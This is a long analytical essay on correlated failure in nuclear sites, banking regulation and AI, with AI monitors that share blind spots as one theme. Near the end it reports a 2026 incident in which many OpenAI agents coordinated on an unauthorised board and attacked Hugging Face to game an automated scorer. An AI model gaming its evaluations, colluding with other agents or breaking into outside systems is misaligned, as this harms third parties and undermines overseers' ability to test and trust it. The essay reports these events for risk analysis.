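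Each regulator is responsible for only one country, so none has to approve the 23-year figure. The United States has just over 90 reactors and would have a damaged core about once a century on average.

The historical record is somewhat worse than the target, but how much worse depends on whether one counts accidents or reactors. Reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would predict about two damaged cores. The three best-known accidents, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, damaged five cores, because three melted at Fukushima. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and every failure were independent, the probability of three or more events would be 32%, and the probability of five or more only 5%. Someone counting accidents could therefore conclude that the industry may have met the target, while someone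 counting reactors could conclude that it probably hasn't. But the 5% figure assumes that the three Fukushima reactors failed independently, which they did not. Including smaller accidents, such as the partial fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would make the record look worse.

Published estimates disagree for similar reasons. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counted Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors as four meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years and concluded that the world should expect a major accident every 10 to 20 years. Counting Fukushima once would halve the underlying rate. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) found that the rate of costly accidents per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, so an average over the whole period may overstate the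 current rate. It also found that a few enormous accidents caused most of the total damage. The rate of such accidents can't be estimated with much confidence from so few cases.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were out of service for maintenance. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling systems still need power. Emergency diesel generators started, but within an hour a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The water wrecked seawater pumps and electrical equipment, and left only one diesel generator able to supply power. Over the next few days, the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

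The reactors had backup generators, but the same flood reached nearly all of the generators or the equipment that connected them. The beta-factor model describes this kind of common cause.

The units also depended on one another. Emergency plans allowed a unit to draw electricity from the one next to it. This worked for Unit 5, because the surviving generator was at Unit 6, but Units 1 to 4 had no neighbouring unit that could supply power. The accidents then spread from unit to unit. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to help Units 2 and 3. Hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed through shared exhaust pipes into Unit 4's building, which also exploded, although Unit 4's reactor contained no fuel.

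*Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic* (2021), a report from the intergovernmental OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, concludes from the accident that reactors and fuel stores on the same site can affect each other, and that simultaneous accidents can overwhelm shared equipment and emergency resources.

The plant's owner had also underestimated the tsunami, preparing for one of about six metres, and that error would have made an analysis of the whole site wrong too. But even with the right height, an analysis of Unit 1 alone could have assumed that Unit 2 would supply power and that the site's emergency staff would be free to work on Unit 1. It would also have given only the chance that Unit 1 melts down, without showing that Units 2 and 3 would probably melt down in the same week.

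### Estimating the risk of a whole site

Nearly 80% of the world's nuclear sites have more than one reactor, but Shahen Poghosyan of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told a recent NRC conference that "we still have one reactor at the time mindset", NEI Magazine reports. There has been some progress since Fukushima. The IAEA published a first roadmap for assessing several reactors together, then a fuller method in its *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023). In Canada, the operator of the Pickering plant assessed its whole site, including spent fuel (Vecchiarelli, Lorencez and Archinoff, *Whole-Site Risk Considerations for Small Modular Reactors*).

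The NRC has now done the same for a site with two nearly identical reactors. Its team directly estimated how often both reactors would fail together, because adding their separate risks would not give that frequency (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026, *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*).

The team first identified events that could affect both reactors, such as earthquakes, high winds, grid failures and the loss of cooling water. They then looked for anything else that connected the reactors, including shared equipment, identical parts and common procedures. Finally, they went through the combinations of failures that could damage one core and estimated how often each would also damage the other. In simplified notation, for each combination,

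frequency of damage to both cores = F × (c + p − c × p).

F is how often events that affect both reactors damage the first core through this combination. The coupling factor c is the chance that the failure which damaged the first core also occurs at the second, and p is the chance that the second core suffers damage for separate reasons. If p is 1% and there is no coupling, both cores suffer damage in 1% of these cases. If c is 0.2, the value the team used for most common-cause equipment failures, the share rises to 20.8%.

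The team estimated a core damage frequency of 1.25 in 10,000 a year for one reactor, slightly above the NRC's objective. The model shows the plant as it was in 2012, before several safety upgrades, and covers only accidents that begin while the reactors are producing power. The estimated frequency of damage to both cores was 1.3 in 100,000 a year, or about once in 77,000 years. If core damage at each reactor were independent, both cores would be damaged in the same year about once in 64 million years. The dependence between the reactors makes a double accident more than 800 times as likely.

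But it barely changes the chance that at least one core suffers damage. The union bound gives 2.5 in 10,000 a year for the two reactors, and subtracting the overlap lowers this only to 2.37 in 10,000. Adding the single-reactor figures is therefore nearly accurate for a regulator who cares only about whether any core is damaged.

Earthquakes account for 53% of the double-accident risk and loss of cooling water for another 25%. In the strongest earthquakes the team considered, damage to one core always meant damage to both. This is partly due to an assumption. Nobody knows how closely the damage to similar equipment in two reactors would match, and the team deliberately chose pessimistic values. Data on common-cause failures are also scarce. Experts at the NRC conference mentioned an industry database with only 100 events and warned against extrapolating from it to failures of five, six or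 seven components at once.

### Limits for a site or a fleet

Better estimates have led few regulators to adopt limits for whole sites. Britain and South Africa have such limits, but both had them before Fukushima. Kim lists Japan, Canada and Finland among the countries that set limits for single reactors. South Korea also calculates its public risk limits for each reactor, although it has sites with more than four reactors.

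None of the limits that Gordon and colleagues list applies to a national fleet. In 1979, however, G. H. Kinchin suggested a risk budget for a fleet, under which each reactor would receive one hundredth of the total acceptable risk if Britain had 100 reactors. The British site limits do not cap the total risk in this way, since ten sites that each had a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an accident killing 100 people could together reach 1 in 10,000.

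The NRC did consider a limit for each site. Its first draft of the safety goals, in 1982, limited the risk to people near a "nuclear power plant site". Some commenters objected that this would hold reactors that shared a site to stricter requirements than identical reactors elsewhere. In 1983, the NRC decided "not to impose a regulatory bias against multi-unit sites" and changed the limits to apply to each plant. NRC staff reconsidered the question in 2005, and a 2007 study considered requiring all future reactors on a site to meet the goals together, without counting existing reactors.

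Regulators have good reasons to set limits per reactor. An operator can control its own reactor's design and maintenance, and under such a limit it does not have to rebuild the reactor because someone else starts another one nearby. Regulators can also compare designs without knowing where each reactor will go. A strict site limit might lead companies to spread the same number of reactors over more sites, which would put more communities at risk and might not reduce the expected number of damaged cores. Reactors on one site can also share pumps and staff, as long as they do not all need them at once.

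But these arguments are mostly about what is fair or practical for operators. Someone living beside six reactors bears the risk from all six. If each contributes 0.1% of that person's other accident risk, the six together contribute up to 0.6%. At the NRC conference, Rocky Summit of the engineering company Enercon raised a similar concern that several radioactive releases could each stay below the legal limit but add up without anyone noticing.

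A regulator can use both kinds of limit. The Czech rules for changes to a plant allow a change that adds less than 5 in a million a year to the risk of fuel damage, but forbid it if the plant's overall risk would exceed 1 in 10,000. The second condition stops a plant from using up its safety margin through many small changes. The AI developers' clauses about "meaningful" increases don't prevent this. The Czech limit on overall risk covers only one plant, but a site or fleet limit could work the same way.

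### What carries over to AI

The Fukushima reactors' emergency plans depended on neighbouring reactors that failed at the same time. AI developers could make the same mistake if they rely on one AI system to detect or stop another. Safety assessors should check whether the flaw that makes a system dangerous could also disable the system meant to detect or stop it.

Other parts of the nuclear approach are harder to copy. Reactors need licences, so a government knows how many it has and can refuse to allow another. Nuclear engineers have data from thousands of reactor-years of operation and from tests of individual parts, but they still struggle to estimate joint failures. There is much less evidence of this kind for AI.

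The harms also differ in scale. Fukushima was a disaster, but most of the world could continue as before and learn from it. A society might reasonably accept one damaged core every 23 years in return for nuclear power, but it could hardly accept a global catastrophe at the same rate. A global AI catastrophe would affect people wherever they lived, while most of a reactor's radiation risk falls on the surrounding region, so a site limit protects the reactor's neighbours fairly well even if nobody limits the national fleet.

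## Banks: how making each one safer can make joint failure more likely

The reactors at Fukushima depended on each other because they stood on the same site, while banks can become dependent on each other by managing their own risks well. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of asset is less likely to fail, but if every bank spreads its money in the same way, the same losses can make them all fail together.

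### The regulator's dilemma

Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues studied this problem after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). In their model, each bank divides its money among several assets, whose values then change randomly and independently. A bank fails if its total losses exceed a fixed threshold. One bank's failure does not cause another's, so banks fail together only because they hold the same assets.

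Each bank is safest if it spreads its money equally across all assets. But if every bank does this, they all have identical holdings, and a loss that ruins one will ruin the rest. The regulator cares how many banks fail at once, because an economy can absorb a few failures much more easily than many. Beale and colleagues therefore assume that the harm to society grows faster than the number of failures. If it grows fast enough, the regulator prefers banks to hold different assets, even though each bank is then more likely to fail. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) calls this a fundamental dilemma for regulators.

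*Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis, 2012) reached a similar result with a model in which the harm falls on depositors who dislike risk. Neither model shows how large the effect is in real banking.

### Three banks and three assets

Suppose there are three banks and three assets. Each asset has a 10% chance of becoming worthless during the year, independently of the others, and a bank fails if it loses at least two thirds of its holdings.

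If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing. All three fail only if all three assets do, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If each bank instead holds a third of every asset, it survives the loss of any one asset but not of two. The chance that at least two assets fail is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Because the banks have identical holdings, this is also the chance that all three fail together. Each bank is now less than a third as likely to fail as before, but all three are 28 times as likely to fail together.

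| What each bank holds | A given bank fails | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset, different for each bank | 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| A third of every asset | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Half in each of two assets, the same two for all | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Half in each of two assets, a different pair for each bank | 1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Society may still prefer the banks that each hold a third of everything, because the expected number of failures falls from 0.3 to 0.084 a year. If one failure causes a loss of one unit and two failures cause a loss of two, the specialised banks are the better choice only if the collapse of all three causes a loss of more than 11 units.

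A bank can reduce its risk further by splitting its money between only two assets, because both must become worthless for it to fail. Its risk of failure is 1% whichever pair it picks, but all three banks are ten times more likely to fail together if they all pick the same pair.

A regulator who could assign a different pair of assets to each bank would escape the dilemma in this example. But the dilemma returns if banks are more fragile and fail after losing only half their holdings. The lowest risk of failure a bank can then achieve is 2.8%, and every portfolio with that risk fails whenever two assets fail. To make it less likely that all three banks collapse together, the regulator would have to let at least one bank run a risk of 10% or more.

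### How a cap can create dependence

Now suppose the regulator caps each bank's failure probability at 5% a year. The specialised banks exceed this cap, so they diversify, and the chance of a total collapse rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. The banks create the common cause of failure by complying with the cap, whereas in the beta-factor model it was there with or without one.

The cap still limits the chance of total collapse to 5%, because the three banks cannot all fail together more often than any one of them fails. But that limit is 50 times the risk of total collapse before the cap.

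How a bank complies also matters. A bank can reduce its risk by holding more capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. If the three diversified banks had enough capital to survive the loss of two assets, they would fail only if all three assets failed. Each bank's risk and the risk of a total collapse would both be 0.1%, even though the banks still held the same assets.

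Rules can push banks toward the same investments. Before 2008, rules in many countries let banks hold little capital against highly rated mortgage securities. Many banks bought them and then lost money on them at the same time. The legal scholar Roberta Romano (2019) argues that when international rules lead banks to follow the same strategy and it fails badly, the damage spreads worldwide instead of staying in one regulator's territory. World Commerce Review's *The paradox of perfect supervision* adds that common standards tend to cover the risks that are easiest to define and measure internationally, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

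But banks would probably become too similar even without rules. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, which gives each bank a reason to take the same risks as the others. A bank also has little reason to care that copying its competitors makes joint failure more likely for them too. So removing a cap would not necessarily remove the dependence between banks' failures.

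### Surcharges after 2008

*Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* describes a shift after the crisis from microprudential supervision, based on the idea that a financial system is stable if each institution is, to macroprudential supervision, which covers the system as a whole. This shift led to a capital surcharge for the world's most systemically important banks. Supervisors score large banks on features such as size and ties to other institutions, and those with higher scores must hold more capital.

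The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reasoned that a bank whose failure would do more damage should be less likely to fail. If its failure would do five times as much damage as a reference bank's, it should be a fifth as likely to fail. This improves on a uniform cap, but it still assesses each bank separately. Two banks with identical loans face the same surcharge as two otherwise similar banks with completely different loans, so the surcharge gives banks no direct reason to hold different loans. *Systemic risk prevention policies targeting systemically important banks* similarly finds that policymakers have paid less attention to the structure of the network between banks than to the soundness of the most important ones.

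Some measures do account for joint failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers, mentions SRISK, which estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a market-wide crisis. A measure like this could distinguish the two arrangements in which each bank has a 1% risk of failing. When one bank fails, another has a 10% chance of failing too if the banks hold different pairs of assets, and a 100% chance if they all hold the same pair. Such estimates are hard to check, though, because system-wide crises are rare.

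Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* (2026) reports that large US banks hold more than twice as much capital as before the crisis, an increase of about $1 trillion. The extra capital should make both separate and joint failures less likely. But regulators introduced stress tests and other rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement is due to the surcharges.

The bank failures of 2023 showed some limits of capital surcharges. Credit Suisse was subject to a surcharge and met its capital requirements, but it still needed a rescue. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed within two months of each other, were not considered important enough for a surcharge. All three relied heavily on deposits too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The US government treated the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature as a threat to the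 whole system. Mondaq also notes that higher capital requirements encouraged lending to move to less regulated firms outside banking, and a cap on banks does not limit the risk those firms take.

US regulators are now loosening some of the requirements. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), proposals from March and related changes would lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion. By December, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its new surcharge rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). In the same week, Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, counted six US banks whose surcharges were higher under US rules than under the international method, which shows that even experts who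 agree a bank is systemically important can disagree about how much extra capital it needs.

### Agents that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee apply the lessons of banking to AI agents, which can take actions such as moving money or changing software. Their August 2026 paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They warn that their numbers are illustrative and do not come from real deployments.

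Their main argument is that a company cannot make a group of agents safe by adding more of them if they all run on the same AI model. In one example, each agent causes 0.15 units of harm on average through its own separate mistakes. There is also a 3% chance that a flaw in the shared model makes every agent cause one further unit. The expected harm is 0.18 units per agent. In a large group, the separate mistakes average out, but the flaw still affects every agent. In the worst 5% of cases, the average harm is

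0.15 + (3% ÷ 5%) × 1 = 0.75 units per agent,

because the flaw is present in three fifths of those cases. Without the flaw, the figure would approach 0.15 as the group grew.

Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with no model in common can still do harm together if they copy each other more under stress. Splitting the agents into groups that don't interact helps, provided the groups don't all come under stress at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, 16 such groups remove about four fifths of the extra risk.

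But they describe the idea that AI agents copy each other more under stress as a conjecture. In an experiment they cite, language models followed the crowd less often than human finance professionals did. The models were somewhat more likely to follow it when instructed to maximise profit, so how much agents copy each other may depend on how companies set them up.

Even if the comparison with banks is right, capital, the main remedy in banking, may not carry over to AI. Capital works because it can replace lost money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing similar can make up for irreversible harm, so companies have to prevent it by removing dangerous abilities from agents or making agents less dependent on one model. In their analysis, companies left to themselves do too little of this because they protect against harm that comes back to them but not against harm they pass on to others. They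 suggest a mandatory minimum level of prevention, higher for companies whose failures could spread further. They also argue that a charge on AI deployments should rise with the number of agents that rely on the same model, partly because a widely used model is a more attractive target for attackers. Unlike the bank surcharge, this charge would directly discourage companies from relying on the same model.

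### If AI developers share a safeguard

An AI developer that must meet an individual cap will look for the training method, evaluator or safeguard with the best record, and its competitors will probably choose the same one. This is mostly conjecture for AI so far, but insurance is a fairly close precedent. European insurers can use only approved risk models, and a few firms supply most of them. *A simulation of the insurance industry* found that relying on too few models made insurers more likely to default, although other researchers cited in the paper consider a systemic crisis unlikely under the current European rules.

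Suppose three AI developers each use their own evaluator, and each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. They then all switch to the same better evaluator, which has a 3% chance of missing the flaw, but if it misses the flaw in one model, it misses it in all three. The chance that at least one dangerous model gets through falls from 27.1% to 3%, while the chance that all three do rises from 0.1% to 3%.

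Sharing the better evaluator therefore makes a catastrophe about nine times less likely if one dangerous model is enough to cause it, but 30 times more likely if it takes all three. There is good reason to think joint bank failures are disproportionately harmful. For AI, we don't know which case is closer to the truth, or how often models with the same safeguard would fail together.

The comparison is also too pessimistic in one respect, because AI researchers can improve a safeguard, while the banks in the example can only rearrange fixed risks. A shared evaluator that missed the flaw less than 0.1% of the time would beat the three separate ones on both measures.

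Developers could also use several evaluators. If every model had to pass all three of the original ones, the chance of missing the flaw would fall to 0.1%, both for a single model and for all of them together. This would take nine evaluations instead of three, and it works only if the evaluators make independent mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee point out that AI monitors built on the same model may share a blind spot. If the errors of N monitors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

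σ² × [(1 − r) ÷ N + r],

where σ² is the variance for one monitor. With a correlation of 0.2, ten monitors reduce the variance to 28% of that of a single monitor, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Even a thousand monitors could not reduce it below 20%.

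## AI models and agents that fail together

The examples of shared AI evaluators and monitors relied on assumptions about how closely their errors match. Researchers have now measured this for ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to test questions and bugs in code. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, far more often than chance would explain. There is much less evidence about dangerous failures, although an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides some.

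In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm and so make the same errors. The obvious remedy is to use different algorithms, but how well this works depends on how different the available ones are.

### Wrong answers to the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 349 language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard (12,032 questions) and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard (14,042 questions). For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

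Pairs of models agreed on an average of 42.3% of these questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed on 12.7% on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and a third on HELM, where each has four. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

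Models with a common origin shared more errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture, with other factors held constant. The company effect was only 2.2 points on HELM and was unclear in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched.

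Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM than on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Compared with two average models, their rate of agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on the leaderboard. These effects remain after accounting for which company made the models, so competition to build the most accurate model might make different companies' errors more alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

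Some of this agreement may come from the questions. The chance figures are accurate only if every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, but question writers usually include a few plausible mistakes. Errors in the answer key would also inflate agreement, especially between good models, which would both be marked wrong for choosing the correct answer.

A more important limitation for risk caps is that the measure covers only questions both models got wrong, so it shows how similar their errors are but not how often they err at the same time.

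Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. Each marker overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. The overestimate was often especially large for models from the marker's own company. An AI monitor could fail in the same way by approving dangerous actions that it would have taken itself.

In a simulated job market, every firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, which is what we would expect from five or six firms ranking at random. Accurate models should reject the same unsuitable applicants even if they are independent, so error doesn't explain all of this overlap. But applying to more firms still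 helps much less than it would if the firms' decisions were independent.

### Forecasts of the same events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was that estimate minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

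The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and correct. The average correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78, almost the same as before. This filter misses questions whose answers leaked to only one or two models, but such leaks would probably make the models' errors less alike.

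A bigger problem is that independent forecasters would not have a correlation of zero on this measure. A surprising event gives everyone a large error in the same direction. Suppose two people know nothing about the questions and choose their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and the correlation between the two people's errors is

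0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.2²) = 0.86.

This is higher than the figure for any pair of AI models, even though the two people have no mistaken belief in common. The human figures also come from earlier research that used different questions. So the study shows that the models err on the same events, but not how much of this is due to shared flaws. Better evidence for a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

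### Which differences between models matter

If a company wants a second model that will not repeat the first one's mistakes, it needs a way to choose one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences in the ordinary text models write can predict which models will fail together. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared every pair of models in two ways.

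One comparison measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The other used file compression. If a program can compress two texts together into little more space than one of them needs alone, the texts have many patterns in common. With C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] ÷ max(C(x), C(y)).

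Tieman and Markou corrected this for how often each byte occurs in the texts, so that the result depended on the order of the bytes. They treat the result as an indirect sign of how differently two models generate text.

They then gave the same models ten standard tests. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one was wrong. Their chance baseline combined each model's error rate with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question matched. Unlike Kim and colleagues' baseline, this largely corrects for wrong answers that many models tend to choose.

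Shared failure, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text by the compression measure and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. For the pairs most and least similar in meaning, the averages were 0.141 and 0.139, so choosing a second model because it says different things would have made almost no difference. After controlling for meaning and accuracy, the average rank correlation between compression distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on all ten tests.

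The effect is modest and leaves most of the variation unexplained. On six of the ten tests, taken individually, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. The chance baseline assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so some of this excess may arise because certain questions are hard for every model.

### Programs that vote

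Software engineers have tried since the 1970s to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. The task was again to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They had 23 models, run in five coding tools, each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

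If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. This comparison understates the dependence, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or a dozen do. Only 21 of the programs failed on any input, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of those programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

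The most common mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they should have calculated the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a straight line, the first circle can be far larger than the second. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' models contained this mistake, although none of the programs from OpenAI's coding tool failed on any input.

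To test voting, Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with the majority deciding each output.

| | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting helps, but if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed on less than one input in a million instead of 131. The vote corrects a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but not one that two of them make, so the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

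Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with twelve models and 224 programming problems. After they removed programs that failed basic checks, the average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for three that voted and 0.91 for five. To judge these gains, they calculated

(actual gain from voting) ÷ (gain expected if failures were independent).

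The result was 0.43 for three programs, 0.44 for five, and 0.24 when all five came from the same model. Asking a model to be creative or to reason step by step made little difference. No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, so a developer may gain more by finding a better model than by adding weaker ones.

Programs could also fail on different inputs because of the same underlying mistake. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had tried to solve a puzzle about a grid's arrangement using only totals such as its size. Comparing which inputs two systems fail on might therefore make them look more independent than they are.

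Catastrophes seem more likely in unusual situations than in routine ones, so it matters whether models' failures overlap more in unusual situations. Nogueira and colleagues measured overlap with a score that is 0 for independent failures. The score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on extreme ones, such as the largest input allowed. However, they used about twice as many extreme inputs as ordinary ones, and the score tends to increase with the number of tests, which probably explains much of the difference.

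They also found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. The first study counted failures on the same input, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers when both models failed. Strong models might avoid the simple bugs that weaker models share but still give the same wrong answer to a hard question, so it is unclear whether progress in AI will make failures more or less correlated.

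### Why different models make the same mistakes

Some situations are difficult for everyone, which makes even unrelated systems fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed for software in 1985. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that two systems fail in situation x. Suppose that, in any given situation, one system's failure does not affect the other. Over all situations, the chance that both fail is

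average of a(x) × average of b(x) + Cov(a, b),

where the covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both systems. For example, suppose each system fails 1% of the time in easy situations and 50% of the time in hard ones, and one situation in ten is hard. Each fails 5.9% of the time overall. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.35% chance that both fail, but the true figure is 2.5%, seven times higher.

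Models from different companies also learn from much of the same data, such as public websites and open-source code. If something important is missing from that data, many models may have the same blind spot. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this for systems that classify people. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and several firms train their models on the same 1,000 examples. The chance that nobody from the group is in the examples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. All the models may then wrongly reject people from that group. If three firms each had their own 1,000 examples, the chance that all three samples missed the group would be 5%.

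Training several models on the same data can still help if the failures come from randomness in training, because another run might turn out better, but more runs won't add necessary information that the data lacks. Attackers could also exploit shared data, since harmful material planted in a public source could end up in several companies' models.

Similar training methods are another possible cause. Companies often train models on human ratings of their answers, and Spiro suggests that this may give different models similar habits, including overconfidence. A developer can also train a model to imitate another company's model, which might pass on that model's errors directly. Or the developer can build on the same base model as the other company, so the two products share most of their components from the start.

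Ghanem adds that systems can share tools, instructions, information sources and ways of checking results. Buying models from two vendors removes only some of these connections. Checks of a different kind, such as mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour, could remove others, but only for the kinds of error they cover. They would not help if the specification were wrong, because every program that met it would have the same fault.

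None of the studies shows how much each cause contributes. Kim and colleagues could not compare training data directly, and the characteristics they did include explain 34% to 61% of the variation in how often models' errors agree. Spiro found that the models' biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT's release. This fits with models learning biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to conclude much.

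### The attack on Hugging Face

Copies of the same model are nearly identical, so they are likely to fail together more often than models from different companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests, broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

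OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mostly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

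Many of the agents had the same reason to cheat. Their exercises were impossible, because the test's designers had not realised that the software couldn't be attacked in the intended way. These agents looked for a general method of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions.

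The agents also shared the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, so much of their joint effort, including the attack, went into getting around a check that OpenAI had not included.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

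This incident is stronger evidence about dangerous failures than a set of wrong test answers, because hundreds of agents attacked a real company. Copies of a model may react the same way to the same impossible task even if they never communicate, but these agents also recruited and directed one another. The other studies do not measure that kind of dependence. Similarly, the accidents at Fukushima spread from one reactor to the next after the tsunami had hit them all.

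The investigation cannot show how much each of these contributed, because it included only agents that had used the message board. That would require knowing how often agents with impossible exercises attempted something similar without any contact with others. For the same reason, the 90% figure describes only agents that were already cooperating without permission. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents OpenAI had started.

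Individual caps can fail when agents communicate, even if each agent's risk is measured correctly in isolation. Suppose a developer tests agents alone and finds that 1% attack an outside system. If 1,200 such agents acted independently, about 12 would attack, and almost never more than 25. But if the agents can influence each other, far more could attack.

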